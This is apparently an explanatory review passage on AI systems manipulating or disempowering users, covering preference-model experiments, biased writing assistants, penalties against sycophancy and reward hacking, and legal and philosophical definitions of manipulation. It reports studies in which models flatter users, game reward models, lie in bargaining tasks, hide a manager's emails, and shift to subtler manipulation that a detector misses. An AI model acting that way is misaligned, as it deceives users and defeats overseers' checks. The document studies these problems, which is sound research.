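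Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each of the 360, and Opus 4.5 labelled each reply as disempowering or not. The researchers compared three ways of choosing among the replies. One used a standard preference model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. The other two used the labels, one to avoid disempowering replies whenever possible and the other to choose them whenever possible.

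Selecting replies with the standard model did not substantially change the rate of disempowering replies compared with choosing at random. The model sometimes chose a disempowering reply when a non-disempowering one was available. This result was milder than users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had suggested, but selecting harder did not protect users either.

### How indifferent is the score?

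A score that ignored users' independence would produce this flat result. The causal diagram partly supports this reading. A preference model scores a reply before the user has reacted to it, so no path leads from the reply through the user's later opinions to the score. Best-of-N selection on a single reply therefore creates no instrumental control incentive over those opinions.

That argument no longer holds if a company trains the assistant on the total score of a long conversation, because an early reply could then raise later scores by changing what the user asks for. The preference model's training data could also contain the missing path. If people preferred some replies because those replies had already persuaded them, the model may have learned to reward persuasion, much as a click model trained on ordinary logs learns how panda posts affect their readers.

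The average rate of disempowering replies can also stay flat when the score is far from indifferent to them. Suppose half the test prompts ask for a decision and half ask the assistant to confirm a conspiracy theory. Selecting replies by a score that rewards helpfulness and honesty might favor the disempowering reply 80% of the time for the first half and 20% for the second. If half of all replies were disempowering to begin with, selection would leave the overall rate at 50%. But if nine in ten prompts asked for a decision, selection by the same score would produce disempowering replies 74% of the time.

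Sharma and colleagues publish four pairs of replies as examples of the model preferring the disempowering one, and these are weak evidence of such a split. All four users are asking what to do, and none has a delusion.

| User's situation | Reply labelled disempowering | Score | Other reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tired and hungry, with a report due | Orders them to eat, rest and then work for 45 minutes | 0.838 | Also says to eat first, then asks what seems doable | −0.139 |
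| A toddler's tantrum over television | Says to hold the limit and supplies the words | 1.246 | Says the same, but adds that the parent knows the child best | 0.559 |
| A divorcing father whose daughter is crying | Says to comfort her, forget tonight's homework and find a therapist | 1.852 | Says to comfort her and return to the homework later, then asks what feels truer to him | 1.226 |
| A roommate who pays bills late | Says to send the message they have drafted | 1.026 | Argues much the same, then asks what the user is afraid of | 0.626 |

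The first user had asked the assistant to "just decide for me", and the higher-scoring reply did. In three of the pairs, both replies give nearly the same advice, so the score may reward directness, or doing as the user asked, rather than disempowerment itself. Like weapon skill for the matchmaker, directness would then be a quality that raises the score and tends to come with influence. A better test would compare two equally direct replies, one confirming a false belief and the other correcting it.

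Telling a hungry person to have lunch also seems to do little harm. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their grader was noisy. It sometimes labelled two replies differently for no apparent reason, or only because one added a phrase such as "you know best". These errors make a flat result less informative, because random labels would have made the standard model's curve flat whatever that model rewarded.

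The prompts were artificial and chosen to be difficult, so the rates don't carry over to ordinary use. Best-of-N is also a limited guide to real training because it can only pick from replies the assistant already writes. A form of manipulation that appears in one reply in 1,000 would turn up in only about 3% of batches of 32, but training could make it common if the score rewarded it.

It is fair to describe the score as nearly indifferent to disempowerment on average across these prompts, but the experiment doesn't establish that it is indifferent in each kind of conversation. Even an indifferent score would offer users little protection, because the rate of disempowerment would still depend on the assistant's other habits. No real person read the replies, so the experiment can't show whether they would have changed anyone.

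### A text-completion tool that shifts opinions

Experiments with writing assistants did measure changes in people. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society (*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, 2023). One group wrote alone. The other two had an assistant based on GPT-3, an early large language model, which offered to continue their text whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made the assistant argue in one group that social media is good for society and in the other that it is bad.

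People who used either assistant were about twice as likely to argue its side in their posts as the control group, who wrote alone. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. Attitudes shifted by 0.22 standard deviations with the favourable assistant and 0.19 with the critical one, which are small effects by statistical convention.

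People who spent four to six minutes writing also leaned towards the assistant's side, so laziness doesn't explain the whole effect on the posts. Few people noticed the slant. Even among those whose view the assistant contradicted, only 30% said its suggestions were unbalanced.

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) looked for the mechanism by analysing 1,291 writing sessions on the same topic and interviewing 19 other writers as they watched replays of their sessions. Suggestions often arrived before writers had finished working out their own ideas. The writers then spent their effort judging and developing the suggestions, but felt fully in control because they could always edit the text. A topic was more likely to appear in the final essay if an assistant had suggested it, even after the researchers accounted for text that writers had accepted directly.

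### What a deliberately biased assistant can show

The completion tool continued the text as instructed, and it was not scored on the survey or otherwise rewarded for changing anyone's mind. Its effect on attitudes was incidental, so an indifferent objective would not have prevented it.

However, Jakesch and colleagues deliberately chose a strong slant to find out how far such a tool could move people, and 86% of its full-sentence suggestions supported the intended side. Their experiment shows that one-sided text can shift opinions without any incentive to shift them. It doesn't show which way an ordinary assistant leans, how strongly it leans, or how long the shift in opinions lasted. It also covers only one topic and one session.

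Bhat and colleagues defend the strong slant as an extreme case that makes the process easier to see. They argue that the same process operates with an ordinary assistant, which must choose some examples and arguments over others. This is plausible, but it doesn't establish how large the effect would be. A rough calculation shows why researchers rarely test a weak slant. Suppose an assistant favoured one side in 55% of its suggestions and the other in 45%, about an eighth of the imbalance in Jakesch and colleagues' experiment. If the effect shrank in proportion, attitudes would shift by about 0.025 standard deviations. An experiment would need around 25,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Yet a shift of that size could matter if millions of people used the same assistant every day, because shifts in the same direction don't cancel out.

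### Assistants that nobody told to take a side

In *Contaminated Collaboration*, Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026) included an assistant without a deliberate slant in their study. They asked 123 students to write a career plan for a person described in a short biography, and varied only the person's name and pronouns. The researchers then compared the share of sentences that described the person as independent or ambitious in plans for men and for women.

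| Assistance | Gap in favour of men (share of sentences) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.117 |
| Neutral assistant | 0.032 |
| Assistant told to follow gender stereotypes | 0.242 |

The gap was smaller with the neutral assistant than with no assistant, so an assistant's influence can also counter a bias people already have. But the neutral assistant was instructed not to use stereotypes, which makes it a poor stand-in for an assistant without that instruction. Working alone, it also recommended male-dominated occupations for about two-thirds of the men and the same share of the women, a tendency that the gap doesn't measure. The study measured what students wrote, and their attitudes may not have changed.

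In other experiments, ordinary assistants changed what people expressed, though not always in the same direction. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 100 people wrote essays on whether money leads to happiness, 55 of them with a chatbot they could use as they liked. Among those who let it write much of the essay, the share of essays that took no side was 69% higher than in the control group, which had no chatbot. People who used it only for information or advice wrote essays much like the control group's. The heavy users found their essays less creative and less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied with them as the other participants were with theirs. They chose to rely on the chatbot, so they may have cared less about the question from the start.

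In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (2026), Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues instead found a shift towards the extremes. In their main study, 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs on political proposals. Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek then wrote another version from the person's rating, notes or full paragraph, which the person could edit. About 10,000 readers, who didn't know which version they were reading, judged writers of the AI-assisted paragraphs 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale and 7.8 points more confident. All three systems produced broadly the same pattern.

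Neither experiment measured whether the writers' own opinions changed, so neither fills the gap in the evidence from the biased assistants. Röttger and colleagues do show an influence on readers, who formed a different impression of what the writers believed.

The writers in the study also show how a score could reward such text without anyone intending it. Most said they did not want AI to make their political views seem more extreme. Yet they preferred the AI version to their own in 63% of cases, often because they thought it expressed their opinion better, and a warning about the distortion made no reliable difference. A preference model trained on those choices would learn to favour the AI version's clarity and detail, and the text it rewards could also make people's views seem more extreme.

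## Penalties and instructions against influence tested on language models

A developer who doesn't trust a preference model's score can add a penalty for influence. During training, the developer can subtract points from replies that show signs of influence, which changes the model itself. Someone who gives a finished model a task can include a penalty in the task's payoffs, which the model may weigh before it acts. They can also tell the model in the prompt not to manipulate anyone. Researchers tested all of these measures on language models in 2026.

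### A penalty on agreeing with the user

*From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) turns Anthropic's published constitution for Claude, a long description of how the assistant should behave, into a checklist of 329 behaviours. A language model scores each reply on the relevant behaviours (89 in these experiments), and the training reward is a weighted sum of the scores. The developer can see how much each behaviour contributes to the reward and change its weight, which an ordinary preference model doesn't allow.

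They found starting weights by having each of three fairly small open models rank replies by the constitution, then fitting the weights to the rankings. The constitution discourages sycophancy, but the fitted weight on it was positive for Gemma 3 12B, near zero for Qwen3 14B, and negative for GPT-OSS 20B.

The researchers then added a penalty:

    new reward = old reward − β · σ · (shift towards the user's opinion + shift away from it)

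Here β is the penalty weight and σ is the standard deviation of the old reward, so at β = 1 each level of shift lowers the reward by one standard deviation. The second kind of shift is included because a model could otherwise look independent by contradicting people.

The researchers trained each model to imitate the highest-scoring reply to each training prompt. They then asked it to rate a text from 1 to 5 after the user had said they liked or disliked it. The gap between the two average ratings shows how far the user's opinion moves the model's rating. As the penalty weight β rose, the gap shrank substantially in all three models. Training used poems and mathematical solutions, but the gap also shrank for written arguments. Some of the gap remained, partly because the grader's mistakes can make even a heavy penalty favor the more sycophantic reply. Scores on 200 general-knowledge questions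 varied little and did not consistently fall as the penalty rose.

In the final version of the sycophancy score, the grader obtains a second reply to the same request with the user's opinion removed, and compares the two replies. Its instructions are to ignore differences in wording, tone, warmth and length. An early version treated praise as sycophancy, so it would have penalised honest praise of a good poem.

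In an invented example, a user says they love their own poem, which the model would otherwise rate 3. The penalty is 0.3 points for each level of sycophancy.

| Reply | Old reward | Sycophancy level | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rates it 3 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Rates it 5 | **2.6** | 3 | 1.7 |
| Rates it 3 for the same reasons, in a much warmer tone | 2.3 | 0 | **2.3** |

The penalty removes the inflated rating, and the warm reply now scores highest. Warmth may be harmless, but if it makes the user fonder of the poem or the assistant, the penalty does not cover that influence.

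The test also measures how much the user influences the model, not how much the model influences the user. A sycophantic rating of 5 may leave the user's opinion unchanged or strengthen it, while an honest rating of 2 may change it completely. Reducing sycophancy could therefore increase the model's influence on users, which many of them would welcome.

### Penalties written while the model trains

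A checklist covers only the problems its writers thought of. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, tried to catch bad behaviors as they appeared. They targeted *reward hacking*, in which a model raises its score without giving better replies. Manipulation would be only one form of it.

In the main experiment, a model learned to reply as a counsellor in text conversations. Its reward came from a preference model trained on the judgements of clinical psychologists. Every five training steps, a second language model read 32 recent replies and looked for a flaw that the high-scoring ones shared. If it found a new flaw, it wrote a penalty for it. A third model checked every reply against the current list of penalties and deducted 0.5 points for each match.

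The researchers tested the counsellor on simulated patients, with another language model rating the conversations from 1 to 6.

| Training | Best rating | Final rating |
|---|---|---|
| Preference model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| With evolving penalties | **3.92** | **3.80** |

With the preference model alone, the preference score kept rising after the quality of the conversations had begun to fall. The penalties largely prevented this decline. The same model wrote the penalties and rated the conversations, but two other judges ranked the two counsellors the same way.

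In one conversation, a client said that talks with an old friend weren't the same because they had both changed. The counsellor trained without penalties replied that the question was no longer how to get the friendships back, but what kind of connection would suit the client now. The penalised counsellor asked what the client felt was most missing from the conversations. The first reply introduced a conclusion, and perhaps a new wish, that the client had not expressed.

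The first penalty in the run covered a similar behaviour, telling clients what they have realised before they have agreed. Of the 20 penalties, it comes closest to a penalty on influence. Many of the others concern style, such as asking several questions at once, explaining a technique at length, or opening with filler. Without penalties, the share of replies beginning with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%.

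A judge had to be able to check every penalty by reading one reply and the conversation before it, so no penalty could depend on what the client came to believe afterwards. The improvement was also partly stylistic. Averaged over the last quarter of training, the penalised counsellor was 0.45 points better overall, and about half of that came from one of five criteria, which rates whether replies sound natural or formulaic.

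Baldo and colleagues also tried to repair the preference model by adding about 15,000 pairs of replies to its training data, each contrasting a good reply with one that showed a known bad habit. They then trained a new counsellor on the repaired model. Quality again rose and then fell, and most of the bad habits that appeared were new.

### When one habit replaces another

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, studied how a penalty on one habit can strengthen another. They trained a small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with a penalty on long replies. The heaviest penalty shortened the average reply from 204 to 170 tokens (words or parts of words), but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty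 was responsible. One likely reason is that leaving out doubts shortens a reply.

The penalty was unrelated to influence, but it would expose a user who can't check the answers to more errors, stated with slightly more confidence. The experiment did not test readers' beliefs.

The researchers also checked for sycophancy and found no significant change, although there was reason to expect one. In a separate set of 14,375 replies to people whom other Reddit users had judged to be at fault, replies that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter on average, so a penalty on length could favour such replies in another model.

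Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no test on a fixed set of replies can show whether a penalty has removed a bias or moved it elsewhere. To find out, a developer has to train a model or select replies using the penalised reward, then check the resulting replies for other habits as well as the penalised one. None of the 30 published methods they surveyed came with all the evidence this requires. Gaebler and colleagues did examine newly trained models, but their general-knowledge and instruction-following tests would not reveal a new way of pleasing users. They acknowledge that their method does not directly control any behaviour missing from their checklist.

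### Training against a detector

In 2024, Williams and colleagues encountered a related problem when they trained a model on ratings from simulated users. They tried to prevent it by continuing safety training alongside training on the ratings, and by using language models to filter problematic replies out of the training data. Both safeguards helped in some settings and backfired in others, and the model sometimes learned subtler forms of manipulation instead.

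A judge, a filter or a checklist is a kind of detector. Training against it rewards the model for fewer detections, which the model can achieve by manipulating less or by manipulating in ways the detector misses. If manipulation gains g points, the detector catches it with probability d, and each detection costs λ, then manipulation scores g − λd. The penalty makes it worse than an honest reply only if

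    λ > g / d

The numbers in this example are invented.

| Reply | Gain | Chance of detection | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open flattery | 2 | 90% | **2** | 1.1 | −2.5 |
| Subtle flattery | 1.5 | 20% | 1.5 | **1.3** | 0.5 |
| Flattery in a form the detector doesn't know | 1 | 0% | 1 | 1 | **1** |

As the penalty rises, the model moves from open flattery, which is detected 90% of the time, to subtle flattery, detected 20% of the time, and then to a form that the detector never catches. The model never becomes honest, although the detection rate alone would suggest that the penalty had completely succeeded. Lamparth and colleagues cite a similar case in earlier research, where a behaviour was covertly re-encoded under a monitor.

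An indifferent objective would remove the gain in the last row only if that gain came from changing users, not if users simply enjoy flattery.

Baldo and colleagues updated the detector during training, which shortens the time a new habit goes unpenalised. This works only for habits that the second model can recognise in the text. A fixed checklist is easier for outsiders to inspect, but it gives the model being trained more time to learn habits that the checklist omits.

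### A cost written into the task

In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) gave six finished models the choice to manipulate or not, in 13,590 runs across six tasks. They varied the incentive, the instructions and the difficulty of the task. Each slope below shows how strongly behaviour changed across the levels of one of these factors, ignoring direction and averaged over the six models.

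| Task | Behaviour measured | Incentive | Slope for incentive | Slope for instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | Overstating how much one values a resource | A penalty for misstatement in the payoff rule | **0.250** | 0.112 |
| Committee | Favouring one candidate in private ratings | Stated points if the candidate does well | 0.181 | **0.327** |
| Inbox triage | Hiding emails on one topic from the user | A stated performance measure | 0.079 | **0.104** |
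| Village | Holding back tokens from a shared pool | A stated bonus for tokens kept | 0.054 | **0.168** |
| Debate | Moving jurors towards a false position | Stated points for moving them | **0.014** | 0.007 |
| Sales | Giving misleading or false answers about a product | Stated points for each sale | 0.010 | **0.026** |

Only Bargaining has a penalty for dishonesty. In it, two agents divide 100 tokens in proportion to the valuations they state. If one agent states 100, an agent whose true valuation is 1 gets about one token if it is honest and 50 if it also states 100. The researchers set the expected penalty for misstatement at 0, 80 or 250. A penalty of 80 roughly cancels the gain from lying in the most unequal pairs, and a penalty of 250 makes lying a clear loss.

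At a penalty of 250, five of the models almost stopped lying. The sixth, Llama 3.3 70B, hardly changed, with a slope of −0.022 compared with −0.16 to −0.40 for the others. Its overall lying rate was not especially high, at 9.5% compared with 11.9% for Claude Opus 4.7. Llama was also the only model in the group without a reasoning mode, and Zaman and colleagues suggest that it wasn't weighing the penalty against the gain.

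Zaman and colleagues conclude that incentives work when they are part of the task's structure and have no effect when the prompt merely states them. Their results support the first claim better than the second. They classify Committee's incentive as structural because a candidate wins or loses. But its prompt only states that the model earns points, much as the Debate and Sales prompts do, and its slope was still fairly large.

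Two models also appeared to respond to the stated incentive in inbox triage. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4 had slopes of about 0.2 for the incentive, slightly below Gemini's slope for instructions and slightly above Grok's. The other four models barely responded. The comparison between tasks is also uncertain, since Zaman and colleagues warn that slope sizes from different tasks are not directly comparable.

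None of these tasks involved training the models, so even the Bargaining penalty was text in a prompt. Unlike the other incentives, it was a number in a payoff rule, so a model could calculate that lying no longer raised its payoff. The other incentives rewarded success at the task and did not mention honesty, so they can't show whether a stated penalty for manipulation would have worked.

### Telling a model not to manipulate

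Zaman and colleagues tested models under instructions that ranged from an explicit ban on manipulation to explicit permission. In their Inbox triage task, the model sorts a manager's email and is under pressure from its prompt to play down one topic, such as billing complaints. The researchers measured how much more often the model misdirected important messages on that topic than other important messages. Under the ban, the difference was below 6 percentage points for five of the models but about 20 points for Llama. With permission, it rose to 72 points for Llama and 25 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Claude Opus 4.7 hid almost nothing under any instruction.

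Good behaviour in one task did little to predict behaviour in another. When the researchers ranked the models by how much they manipulated when permitted to, the average correlation between rankings from different tasks was only 0.055. A developer who finds that an instruction works in email tasks therefore can't assume that it will work in sales tasks.

Debate is the most relevant task for influence because it measured how far the jurors' beliefs moved, although the three jurors were also language models. Instructions barely changed how far those beliefs moved. A debater under a ban argued less aggressively, but its role still required it to defend the false position.

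Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CogManip*, tested instructions in conversations with simulated users who wanted advice or support, for example about a purchase or a career. A language model scored each four-turn conversation on 15 manipulation strategies, from 0 to 10. The researchers then gave two assistants, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4, one of two special instructions. *Guidance* told the assistant to put objective information and the user's autonomy first. *Pressure* told it to seek a particular outcome, such as steering the user to one option or making the user more dependent. These are DeepSeek's changes from the standard prompt:

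| Strategy | Under pressure | Under guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging dependence on the assistant | +0.70 | −1.41 |
| Emotional blackmail | +0.36 | −1.03 |
| Making up facts | −0.47 | −0.60 |
| Claiming false authority | −0.23 | −0.43 |
| Using false concessions or promises as bait | −0.23 | −0.39 |

Guidance reduced all five, but four less obvious strategies became more common, including blurring concepts to avoid a clear judgement and hiding a preferred conclusion behind apparent neutrality. Yue and colleagues suggest that the increase may only reflect caution. That is plausible, because an assistant told not to steer people may avoid firm answers, and a judge could read the vagueness as evasion. The scores don't show whether the models were being cautious or hiding their steering better.

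The standard prompt gave the assistant a hidden goal and a list of the user's weaknesses, and told it never to mention that it was steering the conversation. The experiment therefore shows the effect of guidance on an assistant set up to steer people. Guidance would probably have less to correct in an ordinary assistant.

Yue and colleagues also compared users' views at the start and end of the conversation to score how well they kept their own judgement. For DeepSeek, this score rose under guidance and fell under pressure, while for GPT-5.4 it barely changed under either.

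This is a weak measure of effect. The simulated users were instructed to waver 30% to 60% of the time when the assistant targeted their weaknesses, so part of the measured effect came from their prompts. The same judge scored both the manipulation and the resistance, and its manipulation scores correlated only moderately (0.46) with those of human annotators.

### Penalising the form or the effect

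Most of these penalties and instructions are *form-based*. They apply to something recognisable in the reply, such as a rating that follows the user's opinion, an insight the client never had, or a false valuation. An *effect-based* penalty would depend on how the person changed, like the penalty on predicted preference shifts for recommenders. One type of penalty can apply to a reply when the other doesn't.

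Suppose a user shows an assistant a weak business plan that the user believes is fairly strong. The form-based penalty here applies to flattery and false statements, and the effect-based penalty measures how far the user's opinion moves from what it is now.

| Reply | Effect on the user | Form-based penalty | Effect-based penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains the plan's main flaw | Large change, towards the truth | None | **Large** |
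| Calls the plan brilliant | Small change, since the user already liked it | **Large** | Small |
| Praises nothing, but discusses only the plan's strengths | Moderate change, away from the truth | None | **Moderate** |

The form-based penalty doesn't apply to the honest criticism, which is an advantage for an assistant whose job is to inform people. It also doesn't apply to the one-sided reply, because selective emphasis isn't on its list. The developer could add it, but would still have to anticipate whatever else the list leaves out. The effect-based penalty applies to the one-sided reply without anyone having to describe it in advance, but it penalises the honest criticism most. It also barely penalises flattery unless the measure includes increases in the user's certainty.

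Developers also penalise forms because checking them is much faster than measuring effects on people. Baldo and colleagues' training run had 200 steps with 512 replies each, so a judge had to check about 102,000 replies, which a language model can do. The opinionated writing assistants that Jakesch and colleagues tested shifted people's attitudes by about 0.2 standard deviations, and an experiment needs roughly 400 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of that size. That experiment would test one version of a model on one topic, while training produces a new version at every step.

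Simulated users are cheaper than real ones, but a model trained to leave them unchanged may learn only which kinds of influence their prompts make them resist. It would be more practical to penalize listed forms of influence throughout training, then measure the finished model's effect on real people against a group that used the same model trained without the penalties. This comparison could reveal influence that had shifted to an unlisted form, as long as the researchers asked about the right beliefs.

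## A philosophical account and a law that reach unintended influence

An indifferent objective prevents manipulation only if manipulation requires an intention to change the person. Some researchers who work on path-specific objectives define manipulation as influence that is both intentional and covert. A recommender that gains nothing by changing its users' preferences has no intention to change them, so by this definition it doesn't manipulate those preferences, however much they change. Other definitions don't require that intention, so by those a recommender could satisfy an indifferent objective and still manipulate its users.

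### Influence that ignores people's reasons

In *(Online) Manipulation* (2021), the philosopher Michael Klenk defines manipulation by something the manipulator doesn't care about. A person acts manipulatively if two conditions hold:

1. They aim to get someone to do, think or feel something by a certain method.
2. They disregard whether the method shows that person whatever reasons there are to do, think or feel it.

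Klenk gives the example of a meditation app that sends its users reminders. He asks whether the designers would have chosen the reminders even if these gave users no insight into why meditating might be good for them. If the designers would have chosen them anyway, because reminders keep people using the app, the reminders are manipulative.

This first version depends on someone's aim, which is hard to establish for a recommender. In *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024), Klenk replaces intention with the *function* of the influence. A website that makes subscriptions hard to cancel has the function of locking subscribers in, even if no designer set out to do that. YouTube's "watch next" system has the function of keeping people watching, and it chooses videos regardless of whether they show viewers a reason to watch. Klenk counts both as manipulative, whatever anyone at the companies intended.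 He also switched from calling manipulators "careless" to calling them "indifferent", because many of them plan with great care.

In Klenk's view, someone can manipulate people even while giving them good reasons. His example, taken from the philosopher Moti Gorin, is a politician who offers voters rational arguments only because she expects arguments to win the election. Klenk counts this as manipulation because she cares only about what works.

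### Two kinds of indifference

Klenk's manipulator is indifferent to whether the *means* of influence show people their reasons, while an indifferent objective is indifferent to the *resulting change* in the person. A system can have either kind of indifference without the other, as these invented examples show.

| System | Does it gain from changing the user's preferences? | Does it choose its means to show people reasons? | Manipulative for Klenk? |
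|---|---|---|---|
| Recommender scored on clicks | Yes | No | Yes |
| Recommender scored on the clicks of an unchanged user | **No** | No | **Yes** |
| Tutor scored on a pupil's interest in mathematics, but limited to methods chosen to show why it is interesting | **Yes** | Yes | **No** |
| Library search that chooses summaries to help readers judge which book they need | No | Yes | No |

The recommender in the second row has both kinds of indifference. Its function is still to get people to click, which is a behavior. It also picks posts by their predicted clicks, whether or not the posts show anyone a reason to read them. Most path-specific recommenders would fit this description.

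Suppose a reader whose preferences haven't changed clicks an accurate headline 4% of the time and a teaser, which hides what the story is about, 6% of the time. The extra clicks come from curiosity the reader already had, so holding preferences fixed doesn't remove them. The path-specific recommender chooses the teaser, as an ordinary one would.

Klenk's view doesn't count every side effect as manipulation, however. When the news recommender chooses vivid crime stories, it manipulates the reader into clicking but not into being afraid, because causing fear isn't part of its function. The fear is still incidental influence, and it could be just as strong if an editor had picked the same stories to show the reader why they mattered.

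The view also covers failed attempts. Klenk defines manipulative action but leaves open what it is to be manipulated, so a teaser that nobody clicks is manipulative even though it influenced nobody.

A penalty on influence would not satisfy Klenk either, because it would limit how far the reader's opinions move but the recommender would still choose headlines by their score. The designer would have to restrict how the system influences readers, for instance by requiring each headline to describe what the story contains. Klenk suggests comparing the method a system uses with the one it would have used to reveal reasons, but he says this test needs further work.

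In 2021, Klenk doubted that machines could meet his condition, since most couldn't grasp causes, let alone reasons. That doubt applies less to today's language models, which can explain reasons at length. But a model trained on users' ratings may give reasons only because users reward it for doing so, in which case it is like Gorin's politician.

### Whether manipulation must be hidden

A popular rival account holds that manipulation is hidden influence. Klenk attributes its most forceful defence to Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, who say that a manipulator has succeeded only if the target is unaware of what is going on. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* uses a similar definition. It tests an interface that discloses an assistant's manipulative tactics, and it uses shifts in users' beliefs to check whether disclosure helps. If manipulation had to be hidden, successful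 disclosure would end it by definition, even if users' beliefs shifted just as much.

Klenk gives several cases of manipulation in plain sight. In one, which he takes from Anne Barnhill, a father thinks New York is too dangerous for his daughter to visit. He tells her repeatedly that her parents will be sick with fear, knowing that this will make her feel guilty, and she cancels her trip. In another, a moderate Republican called Marianne believes that Twitter favours emotionally charged posts and knows that the radicals she follows want to provoke her. She still becomes more resentful of the media and the left.

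Klenk also objects that the rival account makes manipulation depend on the victim. On that account, if a car buyer sees through a salesman's appeal to pride, the salesman has not manipulated anyone, although he would have done the same with a less observant buyer. Klenk worries that governments would then prefer educating the public to restraining manipulators.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* nevertheless treats covertness as a likely requirement. It argues that people who know about an influence have been persuaded if they meaningfully assent to it and coerced if they don't. The daughter fits neither description well. She doesn't welcome the pressure, but the paper describes coercion as leaving a person only one acceptable choice, and she could still have gone to New York. Her case is good evidence that manipulation can be open, though hidden influence is harder to resist.

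*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) takes a middle position. Covertness is a useful proxy for manipulation because more covertness means more manipulation on average, but relying on it can backfire in particular cases.

### Whether manipulation must be intended

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* proposes that a system intends a behaviour if people can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. This definition doesn't require a humanlike mind.

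Researchers don't agree on how to measure intent, which makes it hard to apply a definition of manipulation that requires it. Several proposed tests depend on what the system expects its actions to cause, but a language model has no separate list of expectations that a researcher could read. A definition that leaves intent out may count accidents as manipulation. For example, a system that tries random actions during training might once do something covert and harmful that its objective rewards, without doing it regularly.

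Klenk's appeal to function avoids part of this difficulty. It excludes accidental effects but includes a recommender that reliably attracts clicks, even if no one can find a plan inside it. The philosopher Marcia Baron similarly holds that human manipulators need only intend to achieve some aim and be reckless about how they do so. A path-specific recommender that picks whatever post gets the most clicks resembles such a person fairly closely.

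The paper also notes that a language model can learn manipulative behaviour by imitating novels and internet conversations, even if its objective doesn't reward changing anyone. An indifferent objective wouldn't remove behaviour learned this way. Still, the paper predicts that a significant portion of the manipulation that systems learn in practice will come from training incentives, so removing those incentives should help whichever definition of manipulation is right.

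### The objection that too much counts as manipulation

The main objection to Klenk's account is that it is too broad, because people constantly influence each other without caring whether they reveal reasons. A shop plays pleasant music, and a parent distracts a toddler to get the child's coat on. Klenk accepts that his view makes a great many economic interactions manipulative, as well as much of what parents do with young children. He replies that manipulation isn't always wrong. His definition identifies manipulation, and judging when it is acceptable requires a separate moral theory.

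This reply is consistent, but it makes the definition less useful to a designer. If an honest film recommendation and a campaign of emotional blackmail can both be manipulative, a designer still has to decide which kinds of manipulation to prevent. Klenk himself says that avoiding an overly broad classification of generative AI systems remains a key challenge.

Adding harm to the definition would narrow it, but people disagree about harm too. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* points out that deciding which shifts in belief are harmful may be politically contentious. It also rejects the more cautious option of calling all intentional influence manipulative, because this would include a system that orders mathematics exercises to help pupils learn.

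### What the EU's ban requires

Lawmakers have also disagreed about intent. The same paper notes that market manipulation must be intentional to be illegal in the United States, but not in the United Kingdom. The European Union's AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, combines elements of both approaches in Article 5(1)(a), which prohibits certain manipulative systems. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) divide the article into four conditions, all of which must hold:

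1. Somebody places the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have "the objective, or the effect of materially distorting the behaviour" of a person or group. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
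4. The result causes significant harm to somebody, or is reasonably likely to.

There must also be a plausible causal link between the technique, the distorted behaviour and the harm. Companies that break the prohibition face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission says authorities should interpret the prohibitions narrowly because the fines are so high.

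The third condition involves a baseline, which is what people would have decided without the technique. An authority normally assesses this for an average member of the affected group. If a system tailors its messages so closely that an average person's response would indicate little about how others respond, the authority can look at particular individuals.

Harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. To judge whether it is significant, authorities consider how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Requiring significant harm makes the ban much narrower than Klenk's definition. A teasing headline that wastes a minute of someone's time could be manipulative under Klenk's definition, but it would not break this law.

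### A system that nobody meant to manipulate

The word "purposefully" in the second condition seems to require intent, while "effect" in the third seems not to. *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, published before the law was final, took "purposefully" to refer to intent. It used a broad notion of intent to separate a systematic pattern of manipulation from influence that happens by chance.

The European Commission also reads the prohibition broadly, to cover systems that manipulate people without any human intending it. A system may learn manipulative techniques because its training data contain many examples of them, or because it can exploit the human feedback used to train it. The "objective" in the third condition can be the system's own implicit objective. If there is no such objective, a distorting effect is enough to meet the condition.

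The guidelines also depart from the view that manipulation must be hidden. They cover techniques that people notice but can't control or resist, so Marianne's awareness of what her feed is doing would not by itself exempt the feed from the ban.

One exception matters for indifferent objectives. The Commission does not count a system as purposefully manipulative if its manipulative behaviour is "merely incidental" and the company has taken appropriate measures against any significant harm that is reasonably likely. The guidelines don't define "incidental", but the same passage cites *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, which uses the word for things like random chance, in contrast to a systematic pattern. If the Commission means the same, the exception would not cover a recommender that regularly radicalises people because radical posts interest them most, since the radicalisation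 would not be random even though it is a by-product of the recommender's aim.

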